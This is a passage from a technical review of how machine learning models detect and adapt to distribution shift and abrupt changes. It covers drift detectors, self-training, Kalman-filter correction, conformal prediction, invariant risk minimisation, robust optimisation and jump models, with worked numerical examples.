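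Gama and colleagues also used Australian electricity data from 1996 to 1998 to predict whether prices would be above or below their recent average. For the last week of data, the error was 23.5% for a decision tree trained on the whole history, 24.7% for one trained on the last year and 19.9% with DDM. The best of 133 possible training windows, which they found by using the test labels, gave 19.0%. In a second test, on the last day, DDM matched the best window with an error of 10.4%, compared with 12.5% for training on the last year. That day has only 48 half-hour periods, so the difference is between five mistakes and six.

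DDM reacts more slowly after a long stable period because it averages errors over the whole regime. Suppose the error rate is exactly 10% for 1,000 labels and then exactly 30%. DDM issues a warning 49 labels after the change and declares drift after 104. If the stable period lasts 10,000 labels, DDM declares drift 308 labels after the change.

#### ADWIN

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, avoid this slowdown. Their method, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent values, such as errors coded as 0 and 1, and considers every way of splitting it into an older part with $n_0$ values and a newer part with $n_1$. It drops the oldest values if the averages of the two parts differ by more than

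$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}$$

where $n = n_0 + n_1$ and $\delta$ limits the probability of a false alarm at each step. It repeats the test until no split shows a significant difference. The window therefore grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change. A more efficient version, ADWIN2, stores summaries of blocks of values, so it does not have to keep every value or test every split.

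With $\delta = 0.01$, ADWIN needs about 195 labels to detect the same rise from 10% to 30%, whether the stable period lasted 1,000 labels or 10,000. After the shorter period it is slower than DDM, partly because its threshold is valid for any values between 0 and 1 and so allows for more noise than a 10% error rate produces. In return, Bifet and Gavaldà can prove limits on the rates of false alarms and missed changes.

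#### Bayesian change-point detection

DDM and ADWIN decide at each step whether a change has occurred. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead calculate a probability for every possible "run length", the time since the last change. They assume that the data within a run come from one distribution and that its parameters are unrelated to those of earlier runs. The user specifies a hazard rate $H$, the probability of a change at each step. If changes come every $\lambda$ steps on average, with no pattern in their timing, then $H = 1/\lambda$.

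When a new observation arrives, the algorithm updates the probabilities in three steps:

1. For each run length $r$, it calculates how probable the new observation was, given only the data from that run. Call this $\pi_r$.
2. It multiplies $\pi_r$ by the current probability of $r$ and divides the result. A share $1-H$ goes to run length $r+1$, because the run may have continued, and a share $H$ goes to run length zero, because a new run may have begun.
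3. It rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one, and adds the observation to the data of each continuing run.

A small example shows how fast the evidence can build up. Suppose the old error rate is exactly 10%, any new rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and changes come once per 1,000 labels. The probability of $m$ errors in a row is $0.1^m$ at the old rate and $1/(m+1)$ averaged over the possible new rates. The odds that a new run began just before these errors are therefore about

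$$\frac{1}{1000}\times\frac{10^m}{m+1}$$

After three errors in a row the odds are 1 to 4, after four they are 2 to 1, and after five they are 17 to 1.

To predict the next observation, the algorithm averages the predictions for all run lengths, weighted by the probability of each run length. It therefore doesn't need an alarm threshold, and its predictions become less certain just after a change, when the current run contains little data. Adams and MacKay applied it to magnetic measurements taken while drilling a well, and the most probable run length dropped to zero where the average level changed abruptly.

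The number of possible run lengths grows with every observation. Ignoring the least likely ones keeps the average computation per step roughly proportional to the expected run length. Assuming that runs are unrelated is a more serious limitation when the jump is small, because the old data would still have been useful.

### The shortest possible delay

Every detector has to balance speed against false alarms. The cumulative sum test, which Page introduced in 1954, makes this trade-off easy to calculate. Suppose we know that a change would raise the error rate from 10% to 30%. The test adds $\ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10$ to a running score for each error and subtracts $\ln(0.9/0.7) = 0.25$ for each correct prediction, but never lets the score fall below zero. Before a change, the score tends to fall back to zero. Afterwards, it rises by an average of

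$$0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.1} + 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.9} = 0.154$$

per label. This number is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old error distributions, a measure of how easily data can tell them apart.

If the test raises an alarm when the score reaches $\ln(10{,}000) = 9.21$, false alarms come at most about once per 10,000 labels on average. The delay after a real change is about

$$\frac{\ln(10{,}000)}{0.154} \approx 60 \text{ labels}$$

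Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms are rare, no detector can do much better than this in the worst case. Making false alarms 100 times rarer would raise the delay from 60 labels to 90.

The delay depends much more on the size of the change. The table assumes an old error rate of 10% and one false alarm per 10,000 labels:

| New error rate | Delay in labels | Extra errors during the delay |
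|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 | 7 |
| 30% | 60 | 12 |
| 20% | 207 | 21 |
| 15% | 753 | 38 |

Small changes cause more extra errors before the alarm than large ones do, because they take much longer to detect. Detection usually takes longer in practice, since the new error rate is not known in advance.

### Adapting without labels

If no labels arrive after deployment, a model can generate its own. In gradual self-training, a classifier trained on labelled data predicts labels for the next, unlabelled domain. A new classifier learns from these "pseudo-labels" and predicts labels for the following domain, and the process repeats. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, by Kumar, Ma and Liang, explains when this works.

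Suppose two classes lie on a line, one at −1 and the other at 1, with a boundary at 0. Both classes move 0.5 to the right in each period. After one period they are at −0.5 and 1.5, so the old boundary still labels every example correctly, and retraining on these pseudo-labels moves it to 0.5, halfway between the classes. After four such periods, the classes are at 1 and 3 and the boundary is at 2. If the data had moved that far in one jump, both classes would have been on the same side of the original boundary. Every example would have received the same pseudo-label, and retraining could not have separated the classes.

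The important quantity is therefore the size of each step compared with the margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the examples. For linear classifiers, a limit $R$ on the size of the weights corresponds to a margin of $1/R$. Kumar, Ma and Liang require that moving each class to its new position shifts no example by more than $\rho$, where $\rho < 1/R$. They also assume that label frequencies stay the same. The loss after one step is then at most

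$$\frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L + \alpha^* + O\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

where $L$ is the loss before the step, $\alpha^*$ is the lowest loss any allowed classifier could achieve on the new domain, and $n$ is the number of unlabelled examples. As $\rho$ approaches the margin, the first factor grows without limit, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a larger jump.

Even small steps can be risky if there are many of them. The factor is always at least 2, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. Kumar, Ma and Liang construct an example in which the loss also grows exponentially, even with unlimited unlabelled data. They get a better result if each class follows a normal distribution with the same spread in all directions. A classifier that starts close enough to the best one can then stay optimal, provided the classes always remain much further apart than they move in a step.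 Otherwise it would be impossible to tell from the unlabelled data whether the classes had stayed in place or swapped.

In their experiments, Kumar, Ma and Liang used digit images rotated by up to 60 degrees and school portraits. On the portraits, they trained on photographs from 1905 to 1935 and tested on photographs from 1969 to 1973. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Method | Rotated digits | Portraits |
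|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on the final domain only | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data together | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9 | 83.8 |

The second and third methods had access to images from the final domain, so the advantage of gradual self-training came from using the intermediate images in order. It also depended on regularisation, which discourages overly complex or extreme solutions. In a separate test on the digits, accuracy was 83.8% with regularisation and 45.8% without. Pseudo-labels provide little training signal to an unregularised model, because its predictions already match them perfectly.

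*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) later improved the theoretical analysis for general classifiers and loss functions. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) makes the transition between neighbouring domains more gradual by training on pseudo-labelled examples from both and shifting the weight from the old domain to the new one in small steps. The method also updates the model after each small batch, so later pseudo-labels come from a better model. On four benchmarks, its accuracy was 0.9 to 11.2 percentage points higher than the next best method's. It still assumes that neighbouring domains are similar, and smaller training steps cannot supply the intermediate data that are missing when the change is abrupt.

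### Correcting a forecast with new labels

A model trained only on gradual change can still recover from an abrupt one if it receives labels. Gerson, Routtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking*, show this with a method called AURA. Both AURA and Koodos represent a model's changing weights by a shorter vector $z$ that follows a linear law, but only AURA corrects $z$ whenever a new label arrives.

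AURA uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard technique for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. Each update has two steps. The filter first predicts the next state from the learned law, $\hat z_{t|t-1} = F\hat z_{t-1}$, and then corrects the prediction:

$$\hat z_t = \hat z_{t|t-1} + K_t\,(y_t - \hat y_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the true label, coded as a vector, and $\hat y_t$ contains the model's predicted probabilities. The gain $K_t$ determines how strongly the state responds to the error. A learned function then turns $\hat z_t$ into weights for the final layer and some of the normalisation layers. Before deployment, AURA trains this function and the matrix $F$ on many sequences of changing data so that the corrected model predicts well.

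Gerson and colleagues trained AURA on images whose distortions changed gradually. For the abrupt test, they switched without transition to pixelation, low contrast, zoom blur, fog or JPEG compression. The CIFAR-10 images belong to ten categories such as aeroplanes and cats. The table shows the average error in percent for two versions of the function that produces the weights:

| Version | Just after the jump | 10 updates | 20 updates | 40 updates |
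|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 46.0 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 19.4 |
| Nonlinear | 42.4 | 23.3 | 19.1 | 17.7 |

After 40 updates, the error was about 58% lower in both versions, and most of the improvement came in the first ten. Each update used 15 labelled images, so full recovery took 600 labels. The test did not include any other method, so we do not know whether AURA recovered faster than ordinary online training would have.

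Such a comparison exists for gradual change. With 15 labels per step, AURA's error on the same type of images was 14.3%, compared with 22.4% for online gradient descent and 41.8% for the original model. ROID, a test-time adaptation method that uses batches of 100 unlabelled images, reached 16.0%. A method that only recalculated the mean and spread of the network's features from each new batch reached 19.5%. Labels therefore added little here, probably because the distortions changed how the images looked but not what they showed.

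The learned law helps when labels are scarce, but it cannot replace them for long. In simulations of radio receivers, Gerson and colleagues gave AURA six labelled signals either in every frame or only in every fifth frame. AURA got 0.07% of bits wrong with labels in every frame and 4.5% wrong with labels in every fifth. The best competing method's error rates were 1.1% and 22%.

Gerson and colleagues acknowledge that an abrupt shift can make AURA's prediction step misleading. A Kalman filter can also respond too weakly after a long stable period, because its gain depends on its estimate of how uncertain the state is. If each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the filter's estimate and the new state, 35% of the initial gap is left after ten updates. If each update closes half, only 0.1% is left, but the filter also reacts strongly to noise. Gerson and colleagues suggest adding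 a change detector that resets the state or temporarily raises the filter's uncertainty, which would increase the gain only when needed.

### Widening predictions after errors

A system can sometimes indicate its uncertainty before it has learned the new regime. Conformal prediction adds to any model's output a set of plausible labels, or an interval of plausible values, large enough to contain the true answer with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. Drift violates the condition behind the usual guarantee, which is that past and future examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

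Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, remove the condition by adjusting a single parameter after each outcome. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate and $\alpha_t$ the rate that the method uses to construct the set at time $t$. A lower $\alpha_t$ produces a larger set. After each outcome, the method sets

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

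where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ controls the speed of adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001. The parameter therefore stays level on average only if one prediction in ten is a miss.

Adding up the updates over $T$ predictions gives

$$\text{average miss rate} = \alpha + \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

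If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the set includes every possible answer and cannot miss. If it rises above one, the set is empty and always misses. So $\alpha_t$ stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, and the average miss rate approaches the target however the data change. After 1,000 predictions starting from $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the average miss rate is within 9.1 percentage points of the target with $\gamma = 0.01$, and within 1.9 points with $\gamma = 0.05$.

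This guarantee covers the long-run average, so it allows a series of misses after a jump. Starting from $\alpha_t = 0.1$ with $\gamma = 0.01$, up to 12 sets in a row can miss before the method includes every possible answer. With $\gamma = 0.05$ the limit is three, but set sizes then fluctuate more in stable periods. The method also doesn't correct the underlying model. A set that contains all ten image categories is always correct but uninformative, so adaptive conformal inference is most useful as a safeguard while another method retrains the model.

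### Errors before the evidence arrives

All these methods make mistakes between the jump and their response to it, and slow labels can make this period much longer than the detection delay alone. Suppose a clinic makes predictions for 20 patients a day and learns each outcome after 90 days. A change in medical practice raises the error rate from 10% to 30%. The first outcomes from after the change arrive on day 90, and the best possible detector needs another three days to collect 60 of them. By then the clinic has made predictions for 1,860 patients, with about 372 more errors than it would have made at the old rate. The 90-day wait for outcomes accounts for 360 of these extra errors, and collecting the 60 labels accounts for the other 12.

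A faster detector would hardly help this clinic. The clinic could instead obtain some labels sooner, for example by asking doctors to review a sample of recent cases, or it could monitor the inputs, which are available immediately. An input monitor would have detected new measurement codes in hospital records on the first day. But it can also raise an alarm over harmless changes, and it cannot detect a change in the label rule that leaves the inputs unchanged.

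Even after a change is detected, the model needs many new examples to recover. In the earlier example with $d = 10$, the estimation error is still about 0.41 after 60 new examples and takes 1,000 examples to fall to 0.1. A model that already performs tolerably in the new regime would avoid many of the errors made during relearning.

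## Training for changes that cannot be foreseen

Some methods use only past domains to try to train a model that will still work tolerably after an abrupt change, without forecasting what that change will be. Most of them ignore the order of the domains and treat them as examples of how the data can differ.

The risk $R_e(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$ in domain $e$. The pooled model minimises the average risk across domains, so it can do badly in a few domains if it does well in most.

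### Relying on stable relations

Invariant prediction uses only features whose relation to the label has stayed the same in every past domain. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Most cows stand on grass and most camels in deserts, so a classifier that recognises the landscape can do well on these photographs but fail on a cow on a beach. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one domain and 90% in another, the difference shows that the link between animal and landscape is unreliable.

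One of their regression examples shows what a model gains and loses by ignoring an unreliable feature. Suppose

$$Y = X_1 + \varepsilon, \qquad X_2 = Y + \eta$$

where $X_1$ and $\varepsilon$ both have variance $\sigma^2$ and $\eta$ has variance 1. The best linear prediction from both inputs is

$$\hat Y = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_2$$

so its coefficients change whenever $\sigma^2$ does. The best prediction from $X_1$ alone is $\hat Y = X_1$ in every domain. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, the mean squared error is 0.91 with both inputs and 10 with $X_1$ alone. Now suppose $X_2$ comes from a sensor that suddenly reads 10 units too high. The error of the first model jumps to 83.6, while the second stays at 10. A jump in an ignored feature does no harm, but in this example ignoring it makes the squared error 11 times as large as long as the sensor works.

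Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for stable features automatically. It splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features, and a predictor $w$ that uses them:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

The constraint requires one predictor to be the best possible in every past domain, given the features. Features that include $X_2$ violate it, because each domain would need different coefficients. The exact problem is hard to solve, so in practice IRM replaces the constraint with a penalty:

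$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \left[R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\Big\|\nabla_{w}\,R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\Big\|^2\right]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole model and $w$ is a number that multiplies its output. If rescaling the output would reduce the loss in some domain, the gradient in that domain is not zero and the model is penalised.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this version on images of digits in red or green. The task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a random quarter of the labels were wrong, so a model that used only shape could be at most 75% accurate. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test domain. The pooled model's accuracy was 87.4% in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain, compared with 70.8% and 66.9% for IRM. IRM was 16.6 points less accurate when nothing changed and 49.8 points more accurate after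 the jump. With these accuracies, IRM has the higher expected accuracy only if the probability of the jump is above 25%.

#### Which jumps invariance covers

IRM can discard a feature only if the training data show that the feature is unstable. Gradual drift can provide this evidence. For example, if the match between colour and label falls from 90% to 80% over several years, IRM can learn to ignore colour before the relation reverses. But colour looks as reliable as shape if the match was 90% in every past year, and the data then give no basis for dropping it.

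The number of domains also matters. For linear models, the theory requires more than $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently different domains, where $d$ is the number of input features and $r$ the number of dimensions the representation keeps. With ten features and five dimensions, that means more than seven. Arjovsky and colleagues found, though, that two domains were often enough in practice.

Sometimes people can supply an invariance that the data do not show. Nestor and colleagues, for example, grouped old and new hospital codes for the same measurement. IRM could not have discovered this grouping from records that predate the new codes.

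The theory behind IRM also assumes that the expected label, given its direct causes, stays the same. An abrupt change to the whole label rule breaks this assumption. If the crescents make the unexpected half-turn described earlier, a classifier's error rate changes from $q$ to $1-q$, so any classifier that does equally well before and after the turn is no better than guessing.

#### Equal losses

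Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, use a simpler sign of instability, which is that a model's loss differs between domains. A model that relies on colour does better where colour matches the label 90% of the time than where it matches 80% of the time, whereas a model that relies on shape does equally well in both. Their method, V-REx, therefore penalises the variance of the losses. In the notation of *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022), it minimises

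$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big)$$

V-REx also involves a kind of extrapolation, but of losses instead of weights. Suppose a model's loss is 0.2 in one domain and 0.3 in another. If the data then changed again in the same way and by the same amount, extrapolation would give a loss of 0.4. V-REx pushes the losses in past domains to be equal, which removes this upward trend. The method therefore covers future changes that are larger versions of the differences among past domains. These can include shifts in the inputs alone, which IRM does not address.

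Equal losses are a poor goal if some domains are noisier than others. If the lowest possible error is 10% in one hospital and 30% in another, a model can equalise the two error rates only by making more mistakes in the first. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that IRM handles such cases better.

### Preparing for the worst case in a set

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) starts from a set $\mathcal Q$ of distributions that the future data might follow. It then minimises the largest expected loss over that set:

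$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, study group DRO, in which $\mathcal Q$ contains every mixture of $m$ known groups $P_1,\dots,P_m$. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on the groups, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The problem therefore reduces to

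$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

If the groups are past periods, group DRO prepares the model for a sudden return to the conditions of any of them. If they are types of patient, it prepares the model for a sudden change in the mix of patients, like the one in 2020 when hospitals cancelled elective operations. It offers no such protection against a new disease, because patients who have it belong to none of the groups.

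#### What a larger set costs

Suppose a hospital has to plan with a single fixed forecast of daily admissions. There are 100 on an ordinary day and 140 during a flu epidemic. The forecasts in the table minimise the largest error over three different sets of possible futures:

| Futures in the set | Forecast | Error at 100 | Error at 140 | Error at 200 | Error at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 100 | 100 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
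| 100 to 140 | 120 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| 100 to 200 | 150 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 90 |

The forecast of 120, which prepares for an epidemic, has an error of 20 on every ordinary day, and preparing for 200 admissions raises this error to 50. If epidemics occur on 5% of days, the forecast of 100 has an average error of 2, compared with 20 for the forecast of 120. The guarantee also holds only for the admission levels in the set. If admissions fall to 60, both robust forecasts do worse than the ordinary one.

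For neural networks, there is a further difficulty. A large network can classify every training example correctly, which leaves no worst group to improve. On photographs of celebrities, ordinary training and group DRO both had an accuracy of 41.1% on the worst group. Group DRO did better once Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, before the network fitted the data perfectly. The table compares this version with ordinary training, in percent:

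| Task | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water or land birds | 97.3 | 93.2 | 60.0 | 86.0 |
| Hair colour of celebrities | 94.8 | 91.8 | 41.1 | 88.3 |
| Logical relation of two sentences | 82.5 | 81.4 | 65.7 | 77.7 |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 12 to 47 points. This is a good trade if the worst group could suddenly become common. But Sagawa and colleagues already knew which feature was misleading, such as the background behind a bird, and chose the groups accordingly. The test groups were also the same as the training groups. They warn that training against a broader set of distributions, such as all those within some distance of the training data, can produce overly pessimistic models because the set includes implausible distributions.

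Group DRO can keep an unstable feature. In the regression example with the sensor, Arjovsky and colleagues use two training domains, with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. Minimising the larger loss gives $X_2$ a coefficient of 0.95, so a faulty sensor would do as much damage as before.

### Controlling a high quantile of the loss

The worst case may be too rare to justify its cost. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, treat each domain as a random draw from a distribution over possible domains, and ask for a low loss in most of them:

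$$\min_{f,\,t}\ t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_e\big(R_e(f)\le t\big)\ge\alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, for example, the method minimises the 90th percentile of the model's loss across domains. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ minimises the median loss, and $\alpha = 1$ minimises the worst-case loss.

The choice of $\alpha$ determines how rare a regime must be to have no effect on the forecast. In the hospital example, if each day is a domain and epidemics occur on 5% of days, any $\alpha$ up to 0.95 gives a forecast of 100, the same as if there were no epidemics. Any higher value gives 120, the same as the worst-case forecast.

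In practice nobody knows the distribution over domains, so the algorithm, EQRM, calculates the model's loss in each training domain, fits a smooth curve to the distribution of these losses and minimises the $\alpha$-quantile of the curve. The curve extends beyond the largest training loss, which allows for somewhat worse domains in the future. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, differences between the losses matter more, and under certain conditions EQRM makes the losses equal, as V-REx does. On the coloured digits, the two methods reached test accuracies of 71.4% and 71.6% after an initial period of ordinary training, but only 53% and 55% without it.

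Eastwood and colleagues also tested EQRM on two datasets with many domains. In the first, the task is to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras, with 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing. The second concerns the properties of molecules and has 44,930 training domains. The table shows losses over the test domains:

| Method | Cameras, mean | Cameras, 90% quantile | Cameras, worst | Molecules, mean | Molecules, 90% quantile | Molecules, worst |
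|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 | 0.051 | 0.13 | 16.04 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 | 0.052 | 0.12 | 10.81 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 | 0.053 | 0.11 | 7.16 |

EQRM more than halved the worst loss on the molecules, while the mean loss rose by 4%. On the cameras, even the mean improved, possibly because the test cameras were harder than the training ones.

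Successive periods depend on one another, whereas cameras in different places may be roughly independent draws. Thirty months from a single calm regime contain little information about how often regimes change, so $\alpha$ is no longer the probability that the model will do well next month. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that domains are rarely independent in practice and leave dependence over time to future work.

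Estimating a high quantile takes many domains, even when they are independent. The probability that $n$ domains include at least one from the worst tenth is $1-0.9^n$. This is 61% for nine domains, as in the smaller crescents dataset, and reaches 95% at 29 domains.

### How these methods compare with pooled training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) cast doubt on the practical value of specialised methods. It introduced DomainBed, a set of seven image datasets with a common procedure for tuning and testing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare the pooled model with eight specialised methods, testing each on domains left out of training. When they chose settings using validation data from the training domains, average accuracy was 67.0% for the pooled model, 66.0% for IRM, 65.5% for group DRO and 67.2% for the best method, CORAL,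 which makes the mean and covariance of the features similar across domains. No method beat the pooled model by more than one point under any of the three procedures they used to choose settings.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think the pooled model did so well because they used a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and careful tuning. They also point out that in every dataset except the coloured digits, the domain changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to labels, which would leave invariant prediction few misleading relations to remove.

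Their results for the coloured digits show a different problem, which is how to choose settings. With settings chosen on the training domains, IRM's accuracy was 51.8% and the pooled model's was 52.0%, averaged over three choices of test domain. With settings chosen on the test domain, the figures were 70.2% and 58.5%. A model that uses colour scores better on validation data from the training domains, so ordinary tuning favours the model that will fail. A designer preparing for an unforeseen jump has no test data to correct this with.

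Later results are similar for IRM and group DRO. On five of the DomainBed datasets, Eastwood and colleagues report average accuracies of 63.3% for the pooled model, 61.6% for IRM, 60.9% for group DRO and 61.9% for V-REx. EQRM reached 64.1% and CORAL 64.6%. They argue that average accuracy can hide the benefit of methods designed to prevent rare failures, and that datasets with four or six domains are too small to reveal it.

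The pooled model also did better on data split by time. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, trained networks on yearbook portraits from before 1970 and tested them on later ones. The pooled model reached an accuracy of 80.9%, compared with 78.0% for IRM and 76.4% for group DRO. Averaging models without regard to time was more successful in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

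### Weighting the past under random shifts

The pooled model gives every past period the same weight, and the latest model gives all the weight to the most recent one. RIDER, a method from Jeong and colleagues, derives weights between these extremes. It addresses the unpredictable changes that remain after a forecaster has accounted for trends, seasons and known breaks.

Their model divides all possible examples into $m$ small regions. In each period $t$, it multiplies the usual probability of every region by a random factor $W^t$ with an average of 1. The factors of different regions are independent, but a region that is unusually common in one period may remain so in the next. RIDER then minimises a weighted sum of the losses on the last $K$ periods, with weights $\beta_k$ that are non-negative and add up to one. The best weights minimise

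$$\mathbb E\left[\Big(W^{T+1}-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k W^{T+1-k}\Big)^2\right] + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k^2\,r_{T+1-k}$$

where $r_t$ is the ratio of $m$ to the number of examples in period $t$. The first term measures how far the weighted past is from the next period's distribution. The second measures sampling noise, which is large if most of the weight is on a period with few examples.

If sampling noise dominates, the best choice is to pool all the data. If data are plentiful and the factors follow a first-order autoregressive process, in which successive values have correlation $\varphi$, the latest period gets a share $\varphi$ of the weight and all $K$ periods split the rest equally. For example, with two past periods and $\varphi = 0.6$, the latest gets 80%. If $r_t$ is as large as the variance of the factors, its share falls to 59%. A slightly more general process adds weights that decline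 exponentially with age. Jeong and colleagues combine these cases into one rule:

$$\beta_k = \alpha_1\,\frac1K + \alpha_2\,\mathbf 1[k=1] + \alpha_3\,\frac{\theta^{k-1}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\theta^{j-1}}, \qquad \alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3=1$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1[k=1]$ is 1 for the latest period and 0 otherwise, and $\theta$ sets how fast the exponential weights decline. The values of $\theta$ and the three shares come from cross-validation.

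#### Results

On the yearbook portraits, Jeong and colleagues used RIDER to train new final layers for networks already trained by other methods. Accuracy rose for 10 of the 11 methods. The pooled model improved from 80.9% to 84.0%, and the best result was 84.9%. The comparison does not include new final layers trained with equal weights, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the weighting.

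The second test was predicting the next day's volatility for 15 stock market indices from 2006 to 2012, a period that includes the financial crisis. RIDER had lower errors than equal weights or training on the last ten weeks, but about the same errors as the exponential weights already common in finance.

In the third test, RIDER predicted the length of New York taxi rides in late December 2022 from the three previous Decembers. To weight those years, Jeong and colleagues compared travel speeds in November 2022 with those in earlier Novembers. RIDER usually gave no weight to 2020, when the pandemic had changed traffic, and slightly more to 2019 than to 2021. It made smaller errors than weighting the years equally or training on 2021 alone. The weights could adapt here because the November data already reflected the new conditions.

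#### Limits

The model describes many small changes better than a single large one. Because the regions change independently, their effects mostly cancel out. If there are 10,000 regions and the factors have a variance of 1, the share of a label that usually makes up half of the data typically changes by only about 0.5 percentage points. A reversal of every label would be practically impossible under this model.

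RIDER's general rule also assumes that the similarity between two periods depends only on the time between them. The weights therefore reflect how quickly data usually go out of date, even if a jump has just made the data from all but the latest period misleading. Like model averaging, RIDER cannot reproduce a regime unlike any in the past.

Jeong and colleagues say real changes may be more complex than their model allows. They also have no general method for choosing the quantities, such as travel speed, that RIDER uses to compare periods. They suggest hybrid models for data that contain both systematic and random change.

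## Combining forecasts, regimes and fallback models

A system could forecast while the data change smoothly and fall back on a simpler model after a jump. In the earlier example, in which crescents turning 18 degrees per step jumped by an extra 90, linear extrapolation was off by 90 degrees twice. If the system had detected the jump from the first new angle, it could have used that angle as its next prediction, then extrapolated from the first two angles after the jump. Its errors would have totalled 108 degrees, 90 at the jump and 18 at the next step, compared with 180 for extrapolation alone and 180 over five steps for the latest model.

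If the crescents turn $v$ degrees per step and jump by $J$, this combination incurs $J+v$ degrees of error per jump. This is less than the error from extrapolation if $J>v$, and less than the error from the latest model if the jumps are more than one step apart. A false alarm adds only $v$ degrees. The calculation assumes exact angles, a perfect detector and data from after the jump, which TDG does not provide until the next round of training.

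### Models with jumps built in

A switching linear system has several laws of motion and changes between them at random. If $s_t$ is the regime at time $t$, then

$$z_{t+1} = A_{s_t}z_t + b_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \Pr(s_{t+1}=j \mid s_t=i) = \Pi_{ij}$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is noise and the matrix $\Pi$ contains the probabilities of moving from one regime to another. A hidden Markov model with a fixed average for each regime is a simpler version.

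Suppose the crescents turn at 18 or 36 degrees per step and change speed with probability 0.1. While they turn slowly, the average forecast for the next step is $0.9\times18+0.1\times36=19.8$ degrees. Although the model cannot predict when the speed will change, it can identify the new speed from the first observation after the change and apply a law it has already learned.

It can do this only for regimes that occurred in training. A history of 35 domains would contain three or four changes of speed on average, so the model would estimate each switching probability from one or two events. If the crescents turned at a third speed, the model would have no law for it. The hidden Markov model in *Latent States in Neural Networks* never returns to an earlier regime, so it can divide past data into regimes but has no parameters for the next one.

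*Hybrid-time PINNs* (2026) fits smooth motion and jumps together. It uses a separate neural network for each interval between jumps, because a single smooth curve would turn each jump into a gradual ramp. It trains the jump times along with the networks and uses a search to choose the number of jumps and the condition that triggers each one. The method computes each new regime from the previous one and the triggering condition, but data about borrowers or patients rarely come with such a rule.

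#### Learning the rate and size of jumps

Jia and Benson (2019), in *Neural Jump Stochastic Differential Equations*, learn from past events how often jumps come and what they do. The state $z$ moves continuously between random events:

$$dz = f(z,t)\,dt + w(z,k,t)\,dN$$

Here $f$ gives the continuous motion and $N$ counts the events, so $dN$ is zero except when one happens. The probability of an event in a short time $dt$ is $\lambda(z)\,dt$. Each event has a type or a set of features $k$, drawn from a distribution $p(k \mid z)$, and $w$ turns these into a jump in the state. Neural networks represent all four functions. For events at times $\tau_j$, training minimises

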